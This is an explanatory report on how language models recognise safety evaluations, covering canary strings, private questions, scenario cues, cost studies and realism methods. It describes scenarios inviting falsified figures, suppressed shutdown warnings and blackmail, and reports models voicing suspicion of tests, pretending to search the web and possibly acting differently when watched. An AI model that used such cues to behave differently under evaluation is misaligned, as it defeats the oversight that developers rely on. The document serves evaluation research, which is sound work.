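In EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to classify transcripts from two public benchmarks of realistic work, SWE-bench (programming problems from real projects) and GDPval (tasks from many occupations). The model labelled at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation for the conversation, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about the conversation's origin. So the tasks looked useful to GPT-5.4, but it still judged that they came from an evaluation. It may have recognized the benchmarks or responded to other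 cues, such as the explicit signs of evaluation that GDPval transcripts contain alongside realistic work.

The evidence that models recognize a type of question is much stronger, as the experiments on multiple-choice layout show. Models also have plenty of opportunity to learn the type. O'Brien and colleagues' training data included 28.6 million documents from a collection of instructions and exercises that covers many multiple-choice formats. When they trained two of their models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice examples from MMLU, the WMDP scores rose by only about two percentage points, apparently because the models were already familiar with the format.

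### Canary strings and their limits

A canary string is a distinctive, meaningless sequence of characters that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. A developer can search its training data for the string and discard any document that contains it, without having to know the benchmark's questions.

The method depends on everyone who handles the questions including the string, and on the developer searching for it. A person who copies a question to a forum may leave the string out, and so may a model that writes a solution. The search would also miss articles that discuss a benchmark without quoting it, and those may be enough for a model to learn the benchmark's name, subject and typical format.

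Anthropic therefore combines canary strings with two other filters. For multiple-choice tests, it removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs. For tests with longer text, it splits documents into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and removes any document that shares more than 40% of them with a test. An article that quotes only four question-and-answer pairs would pass the first filter, and a thoroughly reworded test would pass both. Anthropic recommends adding canary strings to models' answers as well as to the test questions, since the answers also end up in training data.

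A canary string can also reveal a test. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at the command line, contains such strings. If one remains in a file the agent reads, it is a nearly perfect cue that the task is a test, because almost no ordinary work would contain it. Evaluators should keep the string in the distributed copy but remove it from everything the model sees.

### What private questions can fix

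Evaluators can prevent recall by keeping the questions private, because a model can't have memorized questions or answers that have never leaked. They can also use private questions to detect recall of the public ones, since a model that has memorized the public questions should do worse on the private ones.

The 122 questions that Li, Pan and colleagues withheld could serve this purpose, but they are too few to reveal a small effect. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 122 questions will vary by about five percentage points in either direction by chance. The withheld questions are also more sensitive than the published ones, which may make them harder for current models. Equal scores would not show that the model had failed to recognize the test, because it could recognize both sets and treat them alike.

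Even when a test's questions are private, a model may have practised on public questions of the same kind. The ARC Prize Foundation uses private puzzles to score ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the published puzzles from the first version of the benchmark but did no specific training for the second. On the private puzzles, the model scored 94% on the first version and 69% on the second. The versions may differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how much the practice helped.

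The same would be true of a private version of WMDP. Its questions would still have four lettered options, an exam-like style and a dangerous subject. In the earlier illustration, a lettered question about pathogens gave an 83% probability of a test, whether or not the question had been published. If the model also recalled the question from a benchmark, and that multiplied the odds of a test by another 20, the probability would rise to 99%. Keeping the questions private would prevent only this increase from 83% to 99%.

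Keeping questions private also has drawbacks. At WMDP's rate of about $48 per question, 1,000 new questions would cost roughly $48,000, and evaluators would have to replace any that leaked. Outsiders also could not check the questions for flaws. O'Brien and colleagues found the shortcuts in WMDP because they could download it, and Li, Pan and colleagues published it because private tests were holding back research. A reasonable compromise is to publish most of the questions and keep a private sample large enough to detect recall of the published ones.

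### Separating WMDP from multiple choice

If a model labels a WMDP question as a test, it may be reacting to the benchmark, the subject or the format. The experiments on format by Devbunova, Nayan and colleagues, and Donnelly and colleagues don't show which, because their main results come from other benchmarks, such as MMLU. EvalDetectBench covers many more benchmarks, but its probe questions are only about whether a conversation is a test, not which test it is, so it doesn't separate recognition of WMDP from recognition of multiple-choice questions in general either.

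A study could separate the explanations by comparing P(eval) between sets of questions that differ in one respect at a time:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a higher P(eval) for the first set would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Published WMDP questions and new ones by the same experts | Subject and format | The model recalls the items or knows the benchmark |
| New questions on dangerous biology and on ordinary biology | Format | The subject is a cue |
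| New questions with and without lettered options | Subject | The format is a cue |

The first comparison needs a control, because the new questions might differ from the published ones in some unnoticed way, such as the length of the answer options. Models whose training data end before March 2024 can serve as the control because they cannot have seen WMDP. If they also rate the published questions as more test-like, something other than familiarity explains the difference.

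## Artificial scenarios

A quiz can test what a model knows, but not whether it will lie, hide a mistake or ignore an instruction when it has the chance. To test conduct cheaply, evaluators invent a situation, put the model in it and record what it does. These scenarios have no lettered options and need not come from a public benchmark, but a model can still recognize them as tests because it is hard to invent a believable workplace in a few pages of text.

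### How evaluators build a scenario

Most scenarios, including those about blackmail or sabotage, have the same parts as the example below, which is about a library's story hour.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The model is the office assistant of City Library, and its goal is to keep the children's story hour running. |
| Documents | Four emails and an attendance register. The story hour will close if fewer than 15 children came last week. Eight came. |
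| Tools | The model can read email, send email and edit the register. |
| Opportunity to misbehave | The director asks for last week's figure, and the model could report 16. |
| Scoring | A second model reads the transcript and decides whether the figure was false. |

The tools are usually simulated. A program returns a prepared reply or another language model writes one, so nobody receives a real email. Evaluators can therefore run a scenario thousands of times at little cost. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 workplace scenarios at the AI Security Institute and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. In one scenario, the model chooses which messages a chief executive should see and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI.

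Language models can also write the scenarios. Anthropic uses an open-source tool called Petri, in which an auditor model simulates everything the tested model interacts with. Staff think of a possible failure, describe it as a simulated deployment and run it in Petri, and they do manual work only afterwards. To test Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a similar internal tool, Anthropic wrote about 400 short instructions, and the auditor played out between one and 20 variants of each. The auditor normally has to invent the system prompt, the tools and any code. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) point out in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that the resulting scenarios often contain signs of a test that a capable model can detect.

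Evaluators also have a reason to make scenarios extreme, because models rarely misbehave in ordinary ones. Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they revised them until some appeared. They tried each change on randomly chosen versions and models to avoid tailoring a scenario to one result. But they acknowledge that the finished scenarios are less representative of typical situations and may encourage models to role-play.

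Automatic scoring can also mislead. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns that cheap measures of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, fail in ways people can see only by reading the transcripts. For example, in one scenario used by Järviniemi and colleagues, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as misbehaviour. When they read the transcripts, they found that Claude models had often asked the user for clarification instead.

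### Five cues in the library example

The library's inbox contains too little irrelevant material. All four emails are about the story hour, whereas a real inbox would also have emails reporting a broken radiator, asking about a lost library card and complaining about parking. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the amount of irrelevant material independently of 11 other features. The amount had a modest effect on how often two of the three Claude 4.5 models voiced suspicion of a test.

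Every detail in the scenario also makes lying more tempting. The model has the goal of saving the story hour, the figure is too low, one email mentions that nobody checks the register, and another asks for an answer within the hour. Real correspondence would include irrelevant details, such as a parent who would prefer Saturdays, or another way out, such as a nearby school that could host the event.

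Such pressure affected stated suspicion less than Järviniemi and colleagues expected. A conflict between the model's goal and the wishes of the people around it changed the odds of the model voicing suspicion by at most a factor of two, even though the scenarios often discussed the conflict at length. For example, if a model voiced suspicion in 20% of runs without a conflict, doubling the odds would raise the rate to 33%. Much subtler features, such as whether the documents implied that a person would review the model's actions, had effects of similar size.

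Generic names are a third cue, such as a "City Library" whose director is John Smith and has an email address ending in "example.com". A real library would have a name with some history, and its staff would use nicknames and abbreviations that an outsider might not understand. Singh and Chaudhary found that small models cited artificial details like these more often than larger ones did.

Wording that evaluators copy from one another can have the same effect as a stock name. In many published alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend, evaluators have instructed models to write their reasoning inside a tag called "scratchpad reasoning". Some researchers suspect that models have learned to behave differently when this tag appears. Järviniemi and colleagues detected a small effect of this kind in the most capable quarter of the models they tested.

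Tool replies can contradict each other. Suppose the model opens the register and sees eight children on Tuesday, then sends an email, reopens the same page and sees 11 children on Wednesday. A real register would show the same data both times because it stores them, but a language model that improvises the replies has to stay consistent with everything it has already made up. Simulated people can be inconsistent too. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a simulated user stated a strong political opinion and immediately switched to the opposite one whenever the model offered a more balanced view. After the third reversal, the model objected, "This isn't how people actually change their minds."

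The last cue is an obstacle that has no ordinary cause and seems to exist only to close off the honest alternative. The model tries to ask the director whether he would accept an average over several weeks, but the email tool returns only a message that he cannot be reached, even though he wrote five minutes ago and his calendar is empty. Real obstacles usually have a traceable cause, such as a meeting, an expired password or a server that also fails for everyone else.

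Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features, which did not include names, contradictory replies or unexplained obstacles. The evidence for those cues therefore comes mainly from models' remarks and developers' observations. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that models are getting better at noticing cues such as inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour.

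### What models have said

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for scheming, documented such remarks in Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Its scenarios gave the model a command line and a task that required looking through files. Some of the files revealed that the model's goal conflicted with that of its users or developers, and most of the scenarios then gave it a chance to work against them. In another scenario, the model took a ten-question multiple-choice test and found a note saying that its developers hoped for a poor score and would remove some of its knowledge if it did too well.

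A second model searched the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made these remarks much more often in the scenario with the quiz than in the others. They were harder to count there because the quiz was itself a test, and the searching model produced many false positives until Apollo told it to distinguish the quiz from the hidden test of honesty. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* (Ivanov and Kadochnikov, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also easily recognized Apollo's scenarios as tests when it judged their realism, and that editing the scenarios helped only modestly.

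Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, made such remarks more often than its predecessors. In Anthropic's own tests, about 13% of the auditor's transcripts contained a refusal or comment of this kind, especially when the scenario was implausible by design. The comments often mentioned being tested without identifying a formal safety evaluation. Some of the model's reasons for suspecting a test were poor. In a scenario about AI agents colluding, they included working autonomously and being able to edit configuration files, both fairly common in real use.

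Anthropic pointed out that these scenarios would have looked strange to a human reader too, and that many less obvious ones consistently raised no suspicion. A small review of its tests for dangerous capabilities found no signs of evaluation awareness. Many of those tests are quizzes or technical tasks, which a model may be less likely to comment on than a staged moral dilemma, even if it recognizes both as tests.

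The AI Security Institute and Apollo tested early versions of the same model in their own scenarios. In June 2026, Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, reported results for three Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) says that Neo Research used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test. In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's test, the model is an assistant at a fictional company and discovers that it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive.

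| Tester | Model | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.6% |
| AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5% |
| AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.6% |
| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.1 | 22% |
| Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% |
| Neo Research | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |
| Neo Research | GLM 5.1 (Zhipu) | 39% |
| Neo Research | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 60% |

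Only figures from the same tester are comparable. Claude Opus 4.1 voiced suspicion 14 times as often in Apollo's scenarios as in the institute's, so the choice of scenarios and the counting rules can affect the rate more than the choice of model does. The table therefore cannot show whether Kimi K2.6 recognizes tests better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Constantin also writes that the Chinese models adjusted their behaviour, but a recognition rate cannot show that. The low figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro includes some explicit recognition. According to *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, AI Safety Speaker events' announcement of a talk by Neo Research's founder, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a fictional test scenario.

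### Why a convincing scenario stops convincing

According to OpenAI, an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Newer models are better at finding the flaws in the same scenario. OpenAI sees the same problem in tests that continue real conversations, because an inconsistent simulated reply can reveal that the rest of the environment is artificial.

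The chance that a model becomes suspicious of a scenario can rise quickly with the number of flaws in it. Suppose the model detects each flaw independently with the same small probability *p*, and detecting one is enough to make it suspicious. Its chance of becoming suspicious of a scenario with *n* flaws is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of noticing each flaw | Scenario with 10 flaws | Scenario with 20 flaws |
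|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |

A model with only a 5% chance of noticing each flaw will still become suspicious in most runs of a scenario with 20 flaws. If the next generation is twice as likely to notice each flaw, evaluators have to remove half of them to keep the rate of suspicion the same. These numbers are only illustrative, because some flaws are more conspicuous than others and noticing one or two may not make a model suspicious.

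OpenAI gives no figures for how fast its scenarios lose their realism. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's November 2026 system card as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with the scenarios becoming less realistic.

The evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more mixed. It commented on being tested nearly five times as often as Sonnet 4 in the AI Security Institute's scenarios, but it did only about as well as earlier models when the institute asked it to classify environments as tests or real deployment. If it had become better at detecting flaws, those answers would probably have improved too. Anthropic suspects that the remarks are related to its safety training, which had expanded to cover behaviour broadly similar to what some of the scenarios test. A scenario can therefore also become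 less convincing because a model was trained on similar ones, and fixing contradictory tool replies would do little to prevent this.

When developers reuse a scenario for every generation of models, newer models may recognize it more often, but rewriting it means the scores are no longer strictly comparable. OpenAI faces this problem because it tracks fixed sets of tests across models to see whether known problems are getting better or worse.

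### Recognition without a remark

The figures above leave out cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so, and Apollo's early results suggest that this happens. Models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned testing in at most 1% of runs. But when Apollo showed models a transcript of their own run and asked why the interaction had taken place, they usually described the scenarios about working against users or developers as alignment tests. Priming may explain some of these answers, and changing the transcript's format altered some of them considerably. Even so, the 1% rate does not prove that the models were fooled.

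Evaluators often can't accurately count how many times a model says it suspects a test, because developers may publish only a summary of its reasoning or none at all. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore limited this part of their analysis to models whose reasoning they could consistently read. Counts that include other models will make those with hidden reasoning seem less suspicious than those whose full reasoning is visible.

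Anthropic also found internal signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These signals grew stronger during training and made the model more likely to say it suspected a test. Anthropic expects that scenarios like the ones that prompted such remarks also cause reactions that the model doesn't verbalize. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, "including silently".

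### Suspicion in real use

Stated suspicion can also overstate how well models recognize tests. Every run of a scenario is a test, so a model that voices suspicion there is always correct, even if it would be equally suspicious of a real emergency. A reader of Ivanov and Kadochnikov's post suggested that models may treat any high-stakes situation or serious moral dilemma as a probable test. The reader added that this rule would be fairly accurate at present, since models encounter such situations mostly in tests.

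The subject of a scenario can make it look like a test, however carefully evaluators construct the surroundings. Kissane and colleagues found some evidence for this when they showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts, all of them real, and asked which one in each pair was the test. It tended to choose harmful requests over ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias, so models differ in what they treat as a sign of a test.

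The same bias rarely showed up in what the models wrote unprompted. When Kissane and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful conversations from WildChat, the models' output expressed suspicion of a test only about 1% of the time. The rate in Anthropic's audits was 13%, but those used long simulated conversations, which give a model much more to comment on than a single message.

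A closer comparison comes from an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, as reported by the Argentine news site Infobae. They matched a test of whether models respect warnings with comparable situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The study mainly examined how models' behavior differed between the two, but it also counted how often they said they suspected a test. Six models did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

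False suspicion is therefore common in some kinds of real work, but it does not account for most of the suspicion in this test. The lowest rate for any model in tests is 33.5 percentage points above the highest rate for any model in real use. A developer can subtract a model's real-use rate from its test rate to separate its reaction to a situation from its reaction to the artificial setting. The result depends on how well the real cases match the tests, and Hsu and Arnesen describe their matching as approximate.

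## Whether spending more makes a test harder to recognize

Flaws that reveal a test, such as contradictory tool replies, take time and money to remove. Spending more makes a test harder to recognize if the money goes toward removing those flaws. But much of the cost of an expensive test comes from longer runs, harder tasks or expert time, which can leave the flaws in place.

### Why realism costs money

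Reusing a test spreads the cost of building it. If a test costs *F* to build and *c* to run on each model, the average cost per model over *n* models is *F/n + c*. WMDP cost about $200,000 to develop, which is $2,000 per model over 100 models, but $40,000 per model if evaluators replace the questions after every five models. But each use also exposes the test, so models have had the most opportunity to learn about the tests that save the most money.

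Automatic grading requires an answer in a fixed place and form, such as a single letter in a quiz or a file with a prescribed name in a programming test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, its written reasoning relied largely on cues of this kind, including exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

A convincing environment is expensive because everything in it has to be consistent. A coding session can include hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files that earlier calls changed or on services outside the conversation. To reproduce such sessions, OpenAI started from about 120,000 Codex sessions run by its own staff, for which it had the full state of the code. Few outside evaluators have comparable data. The work also has to be repeated because newer models detect flaws that earlier ones missed.

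### What cheap and deep evaluations cost

According to the AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations of frontier models now require hundreds of millions of tokens. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, 300 million tokens would cost $900. One run of WMDP's 3,668 questions, at 300 tokens each, would use 1.1 million tokens and cost about $3.30. Evaluations that also need weeks of expert red-teaming cost even more.

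Petri audits, in which one model simulates a scenario for another, are closer to the cheap end. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a plain audit at $0.83 to $1.53, depending on the tested model. Running all 149 of the paper's scenarios once would therefore cost about $124 to $228.

Some ways of saving money don't change what the model sees. The institute's open-source tool optstop stops rerunning a task once the estimate of the model's performance is precise enough or is no longer changing. On public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The prompts stay the same, so the test becomes much cheaper but no easier to recognize. The savings may be smaller in tests of dangerous abilities, where a single success can be what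 matters, because optstop requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

### Expensive tests that models recognize

EvalDetectBench does not show that spending more makes tests harder to recognize. If spending had that effect, agent tasks with working environments should have a much lower P(eval) than quizzes or machine-written scenarios. Li and colleagues pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13 benchmarks, and every benchmark had a mean P(eval) above 0.83, including SWE-bench and GDPval, whose tasks imitate professional work. Petri's machine-written scenarios, which cost about a dollar each, had the lowest score by a narrow margin.

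Petri's position depends heavily on one judge, GPT-5.4, which accounts for most of the reduction. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "evaluation" on more than 90% of Petri transcripts. Small differences between benchmarks also mean little, because each judge saw about 50 Petri transcripts and at most 20 from any other benchmark. Li and colleagues do not report what each benchmark cost, so their results compare kinds of test, not prices. The results do show that an elaborate task alone does not make a test look real to these judges.

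One GDPval task was to build a profit-and-loss model in a spreadsheet, and the prompt included the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Li and colleagues asked the three judges whether the conversation came from a benchmark or from production. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the sentence as decisive and called the conversation artificial. GPT-5.4 called it practical, reasoning that the task was a concrete business one and that real work also has review criteria.

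GPT-5.4 usually traced GDPval transcripts to a benchmark, so this answer was unusual. Li and colleagues still report a similar split between the judges on most GDPval transcripts, presumably because GPT-5.4 answered the question about motivation differently. Deleting the sentence would cost nothing, but other cues might remain.

Williams and colleagues compared a broader range of tests with real traffic. GPT-5.2 completed each test, and separate copies of it judged whether each transcript came from an evaluation. The tests included the AIME mathematics problems, SWE-bench, a private question set, a private programming benchmark, and scenarios about scheming and reward hacking (gaming a scoring rule instead of doing the task). In every category, the copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Agent tasks in working codebases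 were about as recognizable as short-answer mathematics problems, and the private tests about as recognizable as the public ones.

The 5.38% false alarm rate may be an underestimate for the programming tests, because the ChatGPT sample excluded Codex. When Li and colleagues had judges rate real coding sessions, the mean P(eval) was about 0.5, although they used other models and questions. GPT-5.2 might therefore also have labelled many real coding sessions as tests.

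Models can also recognize extensive assessments by a developer's own staff as tests. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the assessment's results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR's view is an expert judgement and doesn't measure how often the model recognized the tests.

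### Paying for realism with computing time

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested whether more computing makes an audit more realistic. In a plain Petri audit, the auditor model writes one action per turn, such as a user's message or a tool's reply. In the refined version, it drafts four options for each action. A copy of the tested model criticizes each draft, the auditor revises it, and another copy picks whichever of the two versions looks more like real use. Each draft goes through this process twice, and further comparisons then select one of the four results. One turn takes 12 calls to the auditor, eight for criticism and 11 for comparisons, plus the tested model's reply.

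The researchers measured realism by showing the tested model an audit transcript alongside a real one and asking which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit. If the model couldn't tell audits from real use, the win rate would be 50%.

| Tested model | Cost, plain | Cost, refined | Win rate, plain | Win rate, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
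| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | $19.20 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | $33.80 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | $28.00 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | $23.90 | 14% | 23% |

Spending 18 to 29 times as much made the audits more realistic for all four models, but no model's result came close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Each percentage point of improvement cost about $1 per audit for Sonnet 4.6 and more than $6 for Opus 4.8, which still identified the audit in 93% of pairs. These costs assume that the software properly uses discounts for repeated text. The team's software did not, and its refined audits of Opus 4.8 cost about $79 each.

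Spending the same money on longer audits improves realism less than spending it on refinement. The researchers raised the limit from 30 turns to 235, which cost roughly as much as refinement, and let the auditor go back and try different approaches. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic of the resulting transcripts had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for refined audits of the same scenarios. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the longer audits showed no clear improvement over plain ones. One possible reason is that the selected transcripts were three to five times as long as plain ones. The longer audits did elicit more worrying behaviour, so they may be a better use of money for a developer who thinks the model is not yet adapting to tests.

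Refinement also makes audits less likely to test what they were meant to test, because the most realistic next step is often to leave out the suspicious element. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the audit followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale. The gains in realism persisted in scenarios where the audit still followed its instructions, so they did not come only from dropping the test. The tested model also helps design its own test, which a model that wanted to mislead its developers could exploit. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of such exploitation.

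Their other technique, DISH, runs the tested model inside the software programmers use with it, such as Claude Code or Codex, so the system prompt and tool definitions are authentic. On 24 coding scenarios, the win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three models were not statistically significant. Combining DISH with a version of refinement raised GPT-5.5's win rate to 9%. The team has published the DISH software, so other evaluators do not have to pay to develop it again.

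How realistic an audit seems also depends on which model judges it, so a cheap audit can convince a small model but not a stronger one. In an earlier experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged plain Petri audits more realistic than real conversations in 66% of pairs, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7.

### Borrowing realism from real use

Real conversations already contain the irrelevant details and consistent facts that evaluators find hard to invent. In 2025, OpenAI began having new models continue real conversations, a method then called production evaluations. Williams and colleagues applied a later version to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They measured how often GPT-5.2 recognized simulated conversations when asked, how often it remarked on an alignment test, and how often it reasoned about oversight. All three rates were within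 a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. In the tests for scheming and reward hacking, remarks on an alignment test were at least 67 times as common as in real traffic.

When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the method also predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For disallowed content, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often a model would use the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. A simulation can therefore seem realistic to the model and still give a wrong estimate.

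Williams and colleagues do not give a price. Generating one new reply per conversation is inexpensive, so data is the scarce resource for ordinary chats. Agent sessions also need simulated tools. OpenAI provided the model that simulated them with the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. Without these, a judge model picked the simulated session as the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

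Outsiders can use WildChat, which is free, but its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI conversations. Neither source helps much with very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including one of these failures.

Evaluators can also build an invented scenario around real material. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for its audits of reward hacking. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the models cheated about as often as before. For a developer that already has such files, using them is probably much cheaper than refining every turn. But the audits and tested models differed from those of Ahlqvist and colleagues, so the sizes of the gains can't be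 compared directly.

Anthropic starts some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Kumari's summary of the company's 2026 risk report in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also intends to keep using evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring during deployment. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies the same idea of starting from real sessions to public coding sessions, so researchers outside the company can use it. It also describes LURE, a method that replays a real agent session and adds a single request at the end to test the model's alignment. Evaluators using these methods still have to add whatever they want to test, and that addition may look out of place.

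The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* separates the effect of the environment from that of the task. Staff at the AI Security Institute built their environment by recording the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and copying its tools and how it manages long sessions. On sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged this environment less test-like than plain Petri in 74% of pairs. With tasks from the institute's own work, even the best model identified the simulated version only 62% of the time.

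The sabotage scenarios remained easy to recognize in the same environment. Model outputs often cited the situation's greater sensitivity and higher stakes compared with the real sessions. Better tools and documents can't remove that cue. The institute considers it partly unavoidable because developers probably do not yet use models for such work.

The effect of spending on the environment may not last either. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran a similar check by starting simulations with the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. With the best single technique, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still identified the simulation more than 80% of the time. These models are newer than the ones in the institute's study, but the simulations also differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the change is due to the models.

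### Rewriting prompts on the cheap

Having a language model reword each prompt is far cheaper than any of these methods. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* on 371 role-play prompts that give the model a chance to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each prompt in seven versions, each a single conversational paragraph without headings or labels. The researchers then used a linear probe from Nguyen and colleagues to score how much each version looked like deployment, and kept the highest-scoring one if it scored higher than the original. They also checked all 371 results by hand.

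The share of prompts that the probe classified as deployment-like rose from 14.8% to 26.4% after rewriting. Random changes to the sentences raised it only to 15.1%, so the rewriting did help. But the probe still classified nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts as tests. The average score rose by 30%, from 0.056 to 0.073, which was still below the 0.103 a prompt needed to count as deployment-like. A different measure might show a smaller gain, because the same probe both chose the rewrites and scored them. Devbunova found that such probes also respond strongly to format, and this one used Llama's activations, so the rewritten prompts might not look any more realistic to other models.

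Rewriting can also change what a prompt tests. In one example, the original prompt asks the model to play an employee who wants to damage a rival's reputation and to answer a colleague's question about the rival. In the rewritten version, a user competing with the rival asks the model what to say to the colleague, so the model is advising someone instead of playing a character. The score rises from 0.019 to 0.107, just above the threshold, but any difference in the model's behavior could be due to the new task.

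Producing the 2,597 rewrites would cost less than $10 in computing, assuming each required about 500 tokens of input and 90 of output, at illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Labour would be the main expense, because checking the 371 selected versions by hand would take about 12 hours at two minutes each.

Realistic wording may help single prompts more than long scenarios. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes prompt generators whose individual prompts were harder to tell from real ones. Giving one of them to Petri's auditor made simulated users behave less oddly but did not make the audits as a whole more realistic. The remaining problems were the audits' narrative structure and their harmful scenarios. A screening question has no narrative, so only the second problem applies to it.

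Because rewriting is cheap, the trade-off is weaker for cues in wording and layout. Removing the lettered options from a quiz also requires a new way to grade it, but the grading need not take much computing time. At the same prices, a language model that read 1,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each answer could grade 3,668 open answers for about $22. Labour would again be the larger expense, since experts would have to write the grading criteria and check a sample. These changes would not make a question about pathogens any less unusual.

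### What it costs to check a screen

Before paying for a more realistic screen, a developer can check how recognizable the current one is. Li and colleagues give a formula for the cost of doing this with their method. It covers two stages: trying all the probe questions on a sample of transcripts, and then using only the best ones on the rest. Combined, the two stages cost

*N × [f × K + (1 − f) × k] × [c_in × (o + T) + c_out × r]*

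Here *N* is the number of transcripts, *f* the share of them in the sample, *K* the number of probe questions at the start and *k* the number kept. The first bracket is the average number of calls per transcript, and the second is the price of one call. In the second bracket, *T* is the average length of a transcript, *o* the length of the instructions around it and *r* the length of the judge's reply, all in tokens. The prices per input and output token are *c_in* and *c_out*.

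Suppose a developer checks 500 screening items against 500 real conversations. With Li and colleagues' settings (*f* = 0.2, *K* = 20 and *k* = 5), that makes 200 × 20 = 4,000 calls for the sample and 800 × 5 = 4,000 for the rest. With 200 tokens of instructions, 200 tokens per reply and the same illustrative prices as before, the costs are as follows:

| Transcripts | Average length | Price per call | Full check | Repeat with the chosen questions |
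|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions and chats | 800 tokens | $0.006 | $48 | $30 |
| Agent sessions | 50,000 tokens | $0.154 | $1,229 | $768 |

The developer also has to pay to generate the test transcripts, unless the screen has already been run. Checking is cheapest for short screens because the judge reads every transcript several times. For long audits, checking can cost more than the tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent about $10,000 generating audits for their DISH experiments and $33,200 judging their realism.

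The same method can show whether removing one cue is worthwhile. To test the effect of a sentence about grading, a developer could take 100 short items with and without it and ask five probe questions about each version. That would take 1,000 calls and cost about $6. But if the developer keeps rewriting the items until the score drops, the items may end up fitted to that particular judge model. The developer could check whether the improvement is more general by scoring the items with a second judge model that played no part in the rewriting.

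## What recognition does to a screening result

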